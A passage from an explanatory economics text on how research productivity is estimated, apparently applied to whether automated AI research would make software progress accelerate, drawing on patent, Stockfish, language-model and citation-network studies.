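If so, a typical patent now adds less to growth. The Asterisk article *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* argues that inventions are as good as ever but spread less well. For example, breeders might keep producing better seeds that farmers hesitate to buy. Yields would then stagnate, and Bloom and colleagues' method would count this as a failure of research.

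The Asterisk article draws on a 2025 version of the patent study, which found that firms obtained three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar as in 1977. A breakthrough patent is one whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. The average patent's effect on its owner's share price had fallen, which the article attributes to productive firms finding it harder to take business from less productive ones. But a patent that influences later patents may add little to productivity, so the decline in research productivity could reflect smaller improvements as well as slower adoption.

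Alston and Pardey (2022) object in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?* that Bloom and colleagues divide each year's growth by the same year's researchers. Research adds to a stock of knowledge that contributes to growth over many later years and can also lose its value. A fixed delay matters little when effort grows steadily. If effort grows by 5% a year and takes twenty years to affect growth, the relevant effort is always about 38% of the current year's. Using it raises research productivity by the same proportion in every year, so productivity still falls at the same rate. The delay matters more if the growth of effort has sped up or slowed down.

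Past improvements can also lose value. If pests adapt to a crop's defences, some research is needed just to keep yields where they are. As the share of research devoted to this grows, yield growth per researcher falls even if new improvements are no harder to find.

### Research spread over more products

Bloom and colleagues studied single products because economy-wide totals can mislead. Suppose an economy makes 100 products, with ten researchers working on each, and every product improves by 2% a year. Later it makes 200 products, still with ten researchers on each and 2% annual improvement. The number of researchers has doubled, but growth has not changed. An economist who saw only the totals would conclude that research productivity had halved, although no product has become harder to improve. Several economists built models of this kind in the late 1990s to keep the assumption that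 a constant number of researchers can sustain constant growth.

The results for chips and most crops count against this explanation, because research effort on each of these products rose severalfold without faster growth. But "chips" and "corn" are groups of products, and the number of varieties within each may have risen too. If research were only spreading over more companies, effort within each company would stay constant, but the company data show it grew by between 2.4% and 8.8% a year. A single company can also add products, so this evidence does not rule the explanation out entirely.

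Studying single products raises the opposite worry. Perhaps every product line runs out of improvements, and growth continues because people keep starting new ones, as they did with steam power, electricity and semiconductors. Case studies of old lines would then show only declining research productivity, even if research across the economy were as productive as ever.

To address this worry, Bloom and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which no existing product can improve and all growth comes from new ones. In the equation, A is then the number of products and E is the total number of researchers. If opening new lines were not getting harder, research productivity for the whole economy would be constant. It has fallen 41-fold, so new lines cannot have made up for the decline within old ones, at least if the number of researchers looking for new lines has grown along with the total.

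They acknowledge that this last condition might fail. All the extra researchers may have gone into improving existing products, while a constant number kept opening new lines as successfully as before. They think this is unlikely, because a growing economy would presumably put more researchers into the one activity where returns were not diminishing. Their argument about incentives is plausible, but they had no data on how research divides between old lines and new ones.

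### Which fields have long records

Economists can measure β only where someone has recorded both progress and effort for decades, so the cases Bloom and colleagues kept are not a random sample of research fields. The 2018 slides list technologies they considered but left out because they could not measure the research input: the internal combustion engine, aircraft speed, lighting, solar panels and genome sequencing.

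Fields that kept progressing are probably more likely to have long records. Suppose research effort grows by 5% a year in two fields, one with β = 0.5 and the other with β = 5. The first improves by about 10% a year and the second by about 1%. After forty years, the first field's technology is about 50 times better and the second's about 1.5 times better. The first is more likely to have a well-known trend like Moore's law, the doubling of chip density every two years, and an industry that publishes figures on it. Funders may have abandoned the second long before then. An average over well-documented fields would therefore understate β and overstate r.

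The company data have a similar bias. Bloom and colleagues left decades in which a company's sales shrank out of their main sample, reasoning that innovation does not cause negative growth. When they dropped this requirement and counted growth below 1% as 1%, the three-decade sample grew from 469 companies to 986. Research productivity fell at almost the same rate, by 10.3% a year instead of 11.1%. But β also depends on how fast the companies grew, and adding companies with poor growth would tend to raise β.

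Young fields may also be missing from the sample. In the cancer data, research productivity rose until the mid-1980s and then fell, so research may at first get easier in some fields. Bui (2025), in a presentation on the study, asks whether new technologies usually follow this pattern and names AI and gene editing as fields where research productivity might still be rising. A sample of mature technologies would miss that early phase and make research in young fields look harder than it is.

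### Drawing the boundary for AI

For AI, the field could range from a single benchmark (a standard test of AI systems) to all of computing. The table gives four possible boundaries, with a possible unit of progress for each.

| Boundary | Possible unit | Inside the field | Outside the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| One benchmark | Computing needed to reach a fixed score | Improvements to programs for that task | General AI methods, chips, mathematics |
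| One type of model, such as language models | Computing needed for a fixed level of performance | Model designs, training methods and data for that type | Methods from other types of AI, chips, mathematics |
| All AI software | Research work done per unit of computing | Methods that pass between language, vision and game-playing systems | Chips, mathematics, other software |
| All of computing | Useful work per dollar of computing | AI software, other software, chip design and manufacture | Physics, materials science, energy |

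The field's boundary determines how to count the earlier neural network research behind the chess program Stockfish. That research is inflow if the field is computer chess, but if the field is all AI software, it is the field's own work, and the decades of effort spent on it belong in E. Existing estimates for chess, image recognition and language models mostly use the narrower boundaries.

Research effort and progress should be measured within the same boundary. As with Intel, if an AI company grows much faster than the rest of the field, comparing its research staff with the whole field's progress would make AI research look harder than it is. Leaving out a growing amount of outside work would make it look easier than it is, because the same progress would seem to take less effort.

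The unit needs similar care. Benchmark scores usually stop at 100%, so their percentage growth must eventually end even if systems keep improving. A system that improves from 98% to 99% halves its errors, but its score rises by only about 1%. The amount of computing needed to reach a fixed score has no such ceiling, and researchers can keep measuring it after the best systems have passed that score.

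Under full automation, progress accelerates if λη/β exceeds 1. This condition does not depend on the unit of progress, as long as β and η, which links technology to research work, use the same one. For example, if λ is 0.6, η is 1 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 and progress accelerates. In a unit that grows half as fast, η doubles to 2 and β doubles to 1, so the ratio is still 1.2. But someone who took β from the new unit and η from the old one would get 0.6 and wrongly conclude that progress slows down.

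## Estimating returns from a field's own record

After choosing a field's boundary and its unit of progress, an economist estimates λ, β and r. For software, this takes records of how efficient programs have become and of the research effort behind them, and a method of fitting the knowledge production function to both. In 2024 Erdil and colleagues did this for the chess program Stockfish and four other kinds of software. Most figures people now quote for AI come from that work or from later studies that reused its methods.

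### Building the two records

Stockfish has the best data. Its developers publish how much each new version gains on the Elo scale, which rates chess players by their results against one another. Erdil and colleagues convert these gains into computing time using the Stockfish project's rule that a lead of about 99 points is equivalent to doubling a program's computing time. A version that leads an older one by 198 points is therefore four times as efficient, because the older version would need four times as long to play equally well. They measure effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the platform where developers try out proposed changes. This gives them a daily record of effort and 255 measurements of efficiency between 2013 and 2024.

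In most fields, efficiency is harder to observe. Researchers may pick a score on a benchmark and track how the resources needed to reach it fall over time. Or they may model how performance depends on computing and data, and attribute any remaining improvement to better software. Both methods reduce progress to a single number, although a new algorithm may save far more computing in a large system than in a small one.

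### Dividing one growth rate by the other

The quickest estimate of r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. This ratio equals r exactly on a balanced growth path. It works well for the US economy, where productivity grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014 and research effort grew by 5.15%. The ratio is therefore 0.27, close to the 0.25 that Erdil and colleagues obtain by fitting the whole record.

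The ratio is a very poor estimate of r for Stockfish. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so the ratio is about 2.4, almost three times the fitted value of 0.83. If r is 0.83, testing that grows by 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. Stockfish was improving much faster than this balanced pace, and the sudden gain in 2020 raised the average further.

A field in this position eventually slows down, but that can take a long time. With the fitted λ of 0.39, the gap between actual growth and the balanced pace halves about every eight years once the gap is small, and the whole record covers about eleven years. The error is largest when effort does not grow at all, because technology still improves and the ratio is therefore infinite whatever the true value of r.

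### Fitting the whole record

An economist with many measurements does not need to assume balanced growth. Given trial values of λ and β and the record of effort, the equation predicts how much efficiency should have grown between two dates. Erdil and colleagues add a random term, because progress is uneven, and use maximum likelihood to find the values that make the observed record most probable. For Stockfish, they chose a random term that allows occasional large upward jumps, like the one in 2020.

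Erdil and colleagues estimate r at 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. Tadepalli converts this into a 95% interval of 0.53 to 1.12, so the data favour a value below 1 but don't rule out a higher one. The standard error assumes that the chosen form of the random term is correct, and Erdil and colleagues note that another reasonable choice can change the estimates substantially.

The fit also provides a check on the effort measure, because λ would be zero if testing had no influence on progress. A statistical test rejects a value of zero for Stockfish (p = 0.004). Erdil and colleagues also fitted the equation to the first 80% of the data and used it to predict the rest. The version that included effort gave the remaining data about 16 times the probability that the version without it did. This evidence is useful but not overwhelming, and some of the association may arise because developers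 run more tests when the program is improving quickly. Erdil and colleagues found no way to correct for that.

The US economy fails the same check. The estimate of λ is too imprecise to rule out zero (p = 0.13), so the record gives only weak evidence that more research raised productivity at all. Someone who accepts an r of about 0.25 or 0.3 for the economy has to believe on other grounds that research effort drives productivity. Ordinary regression, a simpler method, could not be used here because it requires technology to rise in every interval, and US productivity fell between 1976 and 1983.

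### Working from a single growth rate

For most software, the only available measure of progress is an average rate over several years. One number cannot determine three unknowns, so Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian estimation, which starts from a prior, a range of values considered plausible in advance, and narrows it using the data. Their prior for r was very wide, with 90% of the probability between 0.027 and 37.5. They measured effort by using OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic papers, to count the authors who published on each subject each year.

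The table gives the results. SAT solvers are programs that look for a way to make a complicated logical formula true. Linear programming finds the best plan under a set of limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule for a fleet of lorries. Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error.

| Field | Kind of efficiency | Doubling time | Median r | 90% interval | Simple ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
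| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Training | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | Data | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | Running | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Running | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |

All four medians are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. That estimate is weakly supported, because Erdil and colleagues derived its doubling time by combining the two-year doubling of Moore's law with a paper's report that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

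The intervals are much narrower than the prior, which is surprising for an update on one growth figure. This is partly because Erdil and colleagues scaled the prior so that steady exponential growth in both efficiency and effort was the typical case. The medians therefore tend to fall near the simple ratio. A single average rate cannot show whether a field was far from balanced growth, as Stockfish was, or whether the equation fits the field at all.

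Epoch AI, where the three researchers worked, puts more weight on Stockfish than on the other four fields because Stockfish has the best data. But a chess program is a poor proxy for a modern AI system. Computer vision is a closer match because its progress came from training large neural networks, but there is much less evidence about it.

### Training, running and data efficiency

For AI that does its own research, the threshold of r = 1 applies directly to running efficiency, the one of the table's three kinds of efficiency that determines how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run. The figures for chess, SAT solvers and linear programming measure running efficiency.

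Training efficiency measures how little computing is needed to produce a system of a given quality. When it doubles, a developer can train the same system with half the computing, but running each copy may take as much computing as before. The developer could instead use the saved computing to train a better system. An r for training efficiency carries over unchanged only if research work rises in proportion to the effective computing used in training. Data efficiency, which measures how little practice or how few examples a system needs, is further removed from research work, because a system that learns from fewer examples may use more computing on each one.

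A well-known attempt to apply these figures to AI is Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson. It gives most weight to computer vision and treats the training figure as a rough guide to running efficiency. OpenAI's work on image recognition gives some support for this, since the computing needed to run a system of fixed quality halved about every 15 months between 2012 and 2017, and the computing needed to train one halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019.

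The same OpenAI figures show how much r depends on the measure of progress. The ratio of 1.45 for computer vision comes from dividing the doubling time for the number of authors, about 13 months, by the doubling time for efficiency, 9 months. If efficiency had doubled every 16 months instead, with the same growth in authors, the ratio would have been about 0.8.

Forethought then raises the estimate for two reasons. First, better training combines with other improvements, such as better prompting and methods that make a trained system run faster, and including these might as much as double r. Second, efficiency figures do not fully capture new abilities, and accounting for these could plausibly double r again. After both adjustments, Forethought's best guess for r is about 1 to 4.

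Forethought then lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2 for a world in which the stock of chips stops growing. In the past, researchers had more computing power every year, which let them run more and larger experiments. Each increase in scale may also have opened up easy improvements that nobody had looked for before, and these would stop appearing if the stock of chips were fixed. Forethought presents all three adjustments as judgements. The final range therefore depends at least as much on opinion about what the records leave out as on the records themselves, and it runs from well below 1 to well above it.

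### Estimates for language models and AI companies

In a 2025 article for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill applied the Bayesian method to language models, measuring effort by published papers. Tadepalli lists their central estimate as 1.89 (interval 1.07 to 3.21). For computer vision, they obtained 1.26 (interval 0.73 to 2.09). In the earlier study, the estimate for computer vision was 1.44, with the field defined by the same OpenAlex headings but effort measured by authors instead of papers.

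Papers are a crude measure of the work done inside AI companies, so Ho and Whitfill tried a second approach. They used OpenAI's staff and computing from 2022 to 2025 and assumed that software had improved at a constant rate. Computing grew at a continuous yearly rate of 1.3, staff at 0.85 and the efficiency of training language models at 1.1, where 1.1 means roughly tripling each year.

To combine staff and computing into one measure of effort, they weighted each by its share of research spending. The reasoning is that a company in a competitive market spends on each input in proportion to what it contributes. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research computing, which puts computing at 59% of the total. A broader calculation gave about 75%, and they used the average, 67%. These numbers imply

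r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

The estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to just under 1 when the measure of effort changes from papers to one company's staff and computing.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026) derive the same rule of weighting inputs by spending. They would also count the computing that companies use to run AI systems that do research, but they found no data on it. They list published estimates of efficiency growth, which differ widely. For pretraining, the long first stage of training a language model, the estimates range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to threefold overall, with 2.5-fold for the largest models. One estimate that covers all stages of training is tenfold. The table combines these rates with Ho and Whitfill's figures for effort.

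| Yearly gain in efficiency | r, counting staff only | r, counting staff and computing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| 2.5-fold | 1.08 | 0.80 |
| 3-fold | 1.29 | 0.96 |
| 10-fold | 2.71 | 2.00 |

Counting computing as well as staff lowers r by about a quarter. The choice of efficiency estimate changes it almost sixfold.

In the most recent estimate, from October 2026, Tadepalli uses the simple ratio but tries to measure running efficiency, the kind that matters for the feedback loop. The main source is the fall in the computing needed to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. The continuous rate is 1.17 a year, but it covers only a few openly available models over a short period, so Tadepalli pools it with three estimates based on training and gets 0.92. Research staff at the leading companies grew at about 0.86, so r is 0.92/0.86, or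 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

Running efficiency measures research work per unit of computing, so the result can be compared with 1 without a separate value for η. In Tadepalli's model, uncertainty about efficiency growth accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress would accelerate, more than all the other inputs together.

### Adjusting for experiments

These values of r describe what happens when all research inputs grow together. If AI took over the research while the stock of chips stayed fixed, the number of researchers would grow but the computing for experiments might not. Ho and Whitfill work out a middle case in which researchers can partly make up for missing experiments. If computing is two thirds of research spending, doubling the number of researchers in this case raises total effort by only 26%, so r has to be multiplied by one third. Their estimate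 for language models falls from 1.89 to about 0.63, the one for computer vision from 1.26 to 0.42, and the one based on OpenAI from 0.96 to 0.32, all well below 1.

Whether the adjustment is the right size depends on how easily researchers can replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* tried to measure this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, but the result depended on an assumption about how large useful experiments must be. If they can be small, researchers and computing can replace each other fairly easily, and dividing by three is too severe. If they must be nearly as large as the biggest training runs, each input is of little use without the other, and computing would limit progress however high r was.

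Forethought points out that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If that requirement fell as fast as the number of AI researchers grew, the number of experiments would keep pace with the number of researchers, and r would need no adjustment. This again requires that small experiments be informative, because the largest training runs will not use less computing power if companies keep using all their chips for them. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing the question directly by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover.

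### Research that the counts leave out

Every measure of effort in these studies leaves out some of the work behind the progress. A count of papers on language models leaves out ideas from other parts of AI. The Transformer, the design behind most language models, uses residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network. These connections came largely from computer vision. A count of OpenAI's staff excludes the academic research that the company builds on, and it also includes employees who do no research.

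Leaving work out of the count changes r only if that work grew at a different rate from the work counted. Suppose AI companies expand from 100 researchers to 1,600 while relevant academics increase from 900 to 1,800, and efficiency improves 16-fold. If we count only company researchers, effort and efficiency both double four times, so r is 1. If we also count the academics, effort rises 3.4-fold, or about 1.8 doublings, and r is about 2.3.

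Ho and Whitfill think real estimates probably err in this direction, because academic staff and computing have grown more slowly than the companies'. But they note that a count of outside ideas may overstate their contribution, since many may not work at the scale of the largest models. The higher figure also applies only if the number of researchers grows everywhere, not just at the companies.

Conversely, the estimate of r is too high when the count leaves out something that grew faster. Paper counts, for example, leave out computing, which has grown very quickly in AI.

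How broadly to count matters most in new fields, because a narrow group that starts from almost nothing can grow much faster than the wider field around it.

Erdil and colleagues found that it is rarely possible to tell from the data which measure of effort is best. The right measure should predict progress most accurately, but in many fields no available measure predicts it noticeably better than assuming that effort has no effect.

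### Separating parallel effort from rising difficulty

A field's record usually gives a much more precise estimate of r than of λ or β. If efficiency and effort both grow at steady rates, the equation fits equally well with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4 or with λ = 1 and β = 0.8, because r is 1.25 in both cases. For computer vision, the top of the 90% interval is about three times the bottom for r, 18 times for β, and about 20 times for λ.

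More data of the same kind do not help much. In the US record, productivity and research effort rise so closely together (their correlation is 0.974) that 67 years of data provide only about as much information as three independent observations for telling λ and β apart. Stockfish is the exception, because its testing rose and fell enough, independently of its efficiency, for Erdil and colleagues to estimate both exponents fairly precisely.

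Whether progress accelerates depends only on the ratio r = λ/β, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Under full automation, each doubling of software quality would then take about 76% as long as the one before. If both exponents were half as large, r would be the same, but each doubling would take 87% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took one year, software quality in the equation would become infinite after about 4.2 years in the first case and 7.9 years in the second.

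The value of 1.40 is also hard to believe. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, doubling their number should make progress less than twice as fast. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic and hope that the ratio is more reliable than its parts.

Assuming a constant λ causes another problem when the workforce becomes very large. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that there is a limit to how much research effort a field can use at any moment. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they can combine their findings and avoid repeating one another's work. Better tools for dividing and coordinating research raise the limit, but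 developing these tools also takes research.

What happens after automation then depends on how fast the limit rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as research effort, the usual result holds, and progress accelerates when r is above 1.
- If it rises more slowly than effort but faster than the technology itself, progress still accelerates, but less quickly.
- If it rises only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

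Past growth rates therefore give a one-sided test. If efficiency has grown more slowly than research effort, Trammell's model also predicts that software progress on fixed chips will not explode. If efficiency has grown faster, progress may or may not explode, because we can learn little from past records about how fast the limit rises.

Trammell proposes an experiment to fill this gap. Researchers would give AI teams of increasing size the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and measure their progress over a fixed period. Since every team would start from the same software, rising difficulty would have little influence, and differences in progress would reflect the returns to parallel effort. Repeating the experiment with better coordination tools would show how much those tools increase the number of AI researchers that can usefully work at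 once.

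## Measuring what a field takes from other fields

The published estimates of r for AI software have no term for knowledge from outside the field. To add one, an economist must find out which fields supply this knowledge and how much each contributes. Researchers can't directly observe ideas moving between fields, so most count citations. Inventors cite earlier patents and scientists cite earlier papers, and these records go back decades.

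### From citations to a map of sources

The table uses invented numbers for three fields. Each row shows one field's citations to patents in each field in a given year, with the share of the row's total in brackets.

| Citing field | To chips | To software | To medical devices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 800 (80%) | 150 (15%) | 50 (5%) | 1,000 |
| Software | 120 (30%) | 270 (67.5%) | 10 (2.5%) | 400 |
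| Medical devices | 60 (30%) | 60 (30%) | 80 (40%) | 200 |

Each row breaks down one field's citations by the field cited. In medical devices, 60% of citations are to other fields, compared with only 20% in chips. Citations also flow unevenly between fields. Software receives 30% of the citations made in medical devices, but only 2.5% of software's own citations are to medical devices.

These shares depend on how the fields are defined. If chips and software were combined into one field called computing, their citations to each other would count as internal, and only 60 of computing's 1,400 citations (about 4%) would go to other fields.

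In *Technology Network, Innovation and Growth*, Huang sorted US patents from 1975 to 2006 into 37 sectors. The share of a sector's citations that crossed sector lines ranged from 17% to 67% and averaged 39%. Huang doesn't make clear whether the sector made or received these citations. Either way, the average would probably be higher with narrower sectors. Huang also found that companies were more likely to enter a sector if it often cited the kinds of technology they already patented.

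### Linked technologies grow together

In *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020) built a map like this for every year from 1947 to 2017. They used 9.8 million US patents granted since 1836, with 91 million citations, in about 650 technologies. When a patent belonged to several technologies, they split its citations among them.

Pichler and colleagues first checked whether technologies grow faster when their sources do. For each technology, they averaged the growth in patenting of the other technologies it cites, weighted by citation share. Technologies whose sources grew quickly between 2000 and 2010 tended to grow quickly themselves. When they replaced the cited technologies with random ones, the correlation averaged about zero.

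To explain the pattern, they extended the knowledge production function. Let K be a technology's stock of knowledge, and let W_ij be the share of technology i's citations that go to technology j. Then

new knowledge in i per year = θ_i · E_i^λ · K_1^(F·W_i1) · K_2^(F·W_i2) · …

The product runs over every technology, including i itself. F is the total feedback. If every stock of knowledge rises by 1%, each technology produces about F% more new knowledge per year from the same research effort. The citation shares divide this total among the sources. On a balanced growth path, the equation becomes

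growth of i = λ · (growth of i's research effort) + F · (average growth of i's sources)

The average again uses citation shares as weights, but now includes the technology itself.

Pichler and colleagues give an example with two technologies, in which λ and F are both 0.5. Research effort grows by 2% a year in the first and 5% in the second. If each technology uses only its own knowledge, they grow by 2% and 5% a year. The first gets one percentage point of its growth from growing effort and one from its own past growth.

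Now suppose that each technology takes half its knowledge from the other. Both then have the same sources, which grow by 3.5% a year on average, so feedback adds 1.75 percentage points to each technology's growth. Growing effort adds 1 point to the first and 2.5 to the second, so they grow by 2.75% and 4.25% a year. The link speeds up the technology with slower-growing effort and slows the other, which now relies partly on a slower source.

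The link also spreads the benefits of new research. If research effort in the first technology grew by 4% a year instead of 2%, the first technology would grow by 4.25% and the second by 4.75%. The second gains half a percentage point even though its own research effort grows no faster. Without the link, the second technology's growth would have stayed at 5%.

Pichler and colleagues fitted the model to the patent record and estimated F at 0.85 using one-year growth rates, 0.93 using five-year rates and 0.94 using ten-year rates. If F were above 1, growth would keep accelerating. In the model, five technologies, including multipurpose hand tools and emergency protective circuits, would benefit more from faster research growth in another field than from the same increase in their own. All five rely heavily on patents in medical diagnosis and surgery.

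### Forecasting with the map

If the links matter, they should improve forecasts. Pichler and colleagues fitted their model to data up to 2002 and predicted the number of patents in each technology for every year from 2003 to 2017. They compared these predictions with standard forecasts that used only each technology's own history.

| Forecast | Average gain in accuracy | Technologies with a gain | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
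|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources' later growth known | 28% | 86% | 69% | 6% |
| Nothing known after 2002 | 20% | 63% | 41% | 18% |

The gains are differences in percentage error. For example, if the standard forecast missed by 60% of the true number, a gain of 20% would mean that the network forecast missed by 40%.

The first row uses the other technologies' growth after 2002, which nobody knew in 2002, so it is not an ordinary forecast. If patenting sped up everywhere after 2002, the sources' growth would reflect this even if no knowledge passed between technologies. The second row is a fairer test, and the gain is still large, but some of it may come from averaging over many technologies, which smooths out chance variation in any one technology's history.

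### Total feedback is not the difficulty exponent

Pichler and colleagues use the symbol β for F. This β is different from the difficulty exponent β, because a higher F makes growth easier to sustain, whereas a higher difficulty exponent makes it harder.

A technology's own feedback exponent, 1 − β, is F times the share of its citations that go to itself. Its inflow exponents are F times the shares that go to each of the other technologies, and they sum to Φ. Because the shares sum to 1, the effective difficulty when all technologies advance together, β − Φ, is 1 − F for every technology. The next table applies this to the three invented fields, with F = 0.9 and λ = 1.

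| Field | β | Φ | r if it advances alone | r if all advance together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.28 | 0.18 | 3.6 | 10 |
| Software | 0.39 | 0.29 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Medical devices | 0.64 | 0.54 | 1.6 | 10 |

Medical devices gains the most when the others advance too, because it takes the most from outside.

With the estimates from real patents, r for all technologies together would be 6.7 if F is 0.85 and about 17 if F is 0.94, so a small error in F changes r a lot. Both values are far above the 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues' estimate implies for the US economy.

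This gap could come from measuring progress in different units. The number of patents can double without productivity rising much. If the economy's difficulty exponent is 3.1 when progress is measured by productivity and between 0.06 and 0.15 when it is measured by patents, then doubling the stock of patents raises productivity by only about 1.4% to 3.4%. Pichler and colleagues list the link between patenting and falling costs as a question for later research.

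F may also be too high. Pichler and colleagues had no data on research effort and assumed that it grew at a constant rate in each technology. But companies often expand research on related technologies at the same time. When demand for smartphones rises, for instance, patents on screens, batteries and cameras may all increase. In the model, some of this increase would appear as knowledge passing between the technologies.

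The model also leaves little room for fishing out. Citations record how earlier work helps later work, but not how it makes later work harder by using up the easy ideas. Because a citation share cannot be negative, a technology's own feedback exponent cannot be negative, so β cannot exceed 1. The earlier example of identical fields with β = 1.5 could not occur in this model.

### Testing whether knowledge moves along the links

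*Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation* (Liu and Ma, 2021) tried to separate knowledge flows from common causes. It mapped citations among more than 36 million patents from over 40 patent authorities, in 131 technology classes, between 1976 and 2020.

Liu and Ma's test uses changes in tax rules, which make research cheaper in some sectors than in others. When such a change increases innovation in one sector, the cause is the tax rule, not a rise in demand that also affects neighbouring sectors. They found that a sector's innovation rose after innovation had risen in the sectors it cites (its upstream sectors), but did not respond to earlier innovation in the sectors that cite it (its downstream sectors). A common cause would probably have produced a correlation in both directions, so this result is much better evidence of knowledge flows than the fact that linked technologies grow together.

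Liu and Ma found that knowledge spread much more strongly through citation links than through links between buyers and suppliers, where a carmaker, for example, might learn from the chips it buys. The two networks are only weakly correlated, so an economist cannot use trade between industries in place of a citation map.

Medical science, computing and semiconductors are among the most central technologies on the map. Countries also draw on each other's research. About 70% of the citations in US patents go to other US patents, but the domestic share is well below half in China, South Korea and Germany. Comparing German progress with German research effort therefore leaves out much of the research behind that progress.

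### Where AI research gets its ideas

AI researchers present much of their work at conferences, so conference papers are the usual source for mapping AI. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) traces the citations of 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. It divides AI into five subfields: machine learning, computer vision, language processing, web search and general AI. The table shows some of the main outside sources for four of them.

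| Subfield | Outside sources and their shares |
|---|---|
| Machine learning | Statistics and statistical physics (30%), engineering such as control systems (20%) |
| General AI | Engineering such as control systems (20%) |
| Computer vision | Engineering such as signal processing (over 40%) |
| Language processing | Linguistics, cognitive neuroscience, psychology (no shares given) |

Li and colleagues found that statistics and statistical physics mainly supply methods to AI and take relatively little back. They group the two fields together, so the contribution of physics alone is unclear. Some of their other labels look doubtful, such as computational mechanics (the computer simulation of physical systems), which appears as a leading source for both computer vision and web search.

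Figures for computer science as a whole are a poor substitute for figures on AI. *The rise and rise of interdisciplinary research*, from 2019, found that computer scientists cite quantum physics far more than any other part of physics. Much of that citing probably comes from research on quantum computing, which has little to do with AI.

Within AI, machine learning supplies methods to the other subfields. Li and colleagues compared citations between subfields with the number expected by chance, given how many papers each had published. Over the period they studied, citations from computer vision to machine learning rose from 0.8 to 1.3 times the expected number, and those from language processing rose from 0.6 to 1.1 times. Machine learning papers cite the other subfields at less than a third of the expected rate.

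Knowledge flows both ways between AI and neuroscience. *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience* (Fontaine, Gargiulo and colleagues, 2023) describes how psychologists' models of the mind became the basis of artificial neural networks. AI methods later spread into neuroscience, where they appeared in about 10% of papers by 2019.

### Whether the outside share is rising

The longest record covers language processing, where the share of citations going to distant fields has fallen. In *We are Who We Cite*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023) studied 3.1 million citations in about 77,000 papers. The share going to computer science, which includes AI, rose from 54% in 1990 to 83% in 2020. The share going to other language-processing papers rose from 5% in 1980 to 40% in 2020.

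Linguistics' share of citations to fields outside computer science fell from 60% in 2000 to 27% in 2020, while mathematics' share rose sharply. Wahle and colleagues suggest that this shift reflects the growing use of mathematics-heavy methods such as deep learning.

The rise in self-citation does not necessarily mean that language processing learns less from other fields. In 1980 the field was small, so its researchers had few papers within it to cite. By 2022 its rate of self-citation had only reached the average for all fields. Outside ideas can also arrive indirectly, when a new paper cites a language-processing paper that drew on statistics.

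The number of citations to other fields can also grow while their share of all citations falls. According to *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026), the yearly output of the main language-processing conferences has grown about ninefold. If each paper cited as many works as before, halving the share of citations to other fields would still leave 4.5 times as many of them.

Li and colleagues measured the variety of each paper's sources by its entropy, which is higher when a paper cites more disciplines and cites them more evenly. Machine learning scores about 1.9 and the other four subfields about 1.5. If the entropy is calculated with natural logarithms, a score of 1.9 is equivalent to citing about seven disciplines equally, and 1.5 to citing between four and five. The scores have barely changed since 2000, so they give little support to Li and colleagues' claim that all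 five subfields have come to rely more on outside disciplines.

They also found that papers in most subfields now cite their own subfield less, relative to chance. For general AI, the ratio fell from 2.0 to 0.4, though for computer vision it rose from 4.1 to 6.2. But this comparison covers only citations among the five subfields, so it doesn't measure citations to fields such as statistics or physics. General AI papers may simply be citing more machine learning.

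The stable variety and the falling outside share in language processing may both be real, because Li and colleagues count branches of computer science as separate disciplines. A researcher who replaces citations to linguistics with citations to information systems can cite the same variety of disciplines while citing less work from outside computer science. There is no good evidence that AI's outside share is rising, and in language processing it fell until at least 2020.

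Even that trend depends on where researchers publish. Wahle and colleagues counted a paper as language processing only if it appeared in the field's main archive. But *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences*, a study of 63,000 papers, shows language research moving steadily to general machine-learning conferences. The paper that introduced GPT-3, one of the first well-known large language models, appeared at one of those conferences. When a language-processing researcher cites it, Wahle and colleagues' method counts the citation as going to another field, although the subject is the same.

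### What citations leave out

A paper may cite a study because it depends on that study's ideas, or only as one of many in its introduction. *How Do We Engage with Other Disciplines?* (2026) found that about 41% of the references in language-processing papers on social science went outside computer science and linguistics. That share is large, but the count alone cannot separate methods that researchers used from work they only mentioned.

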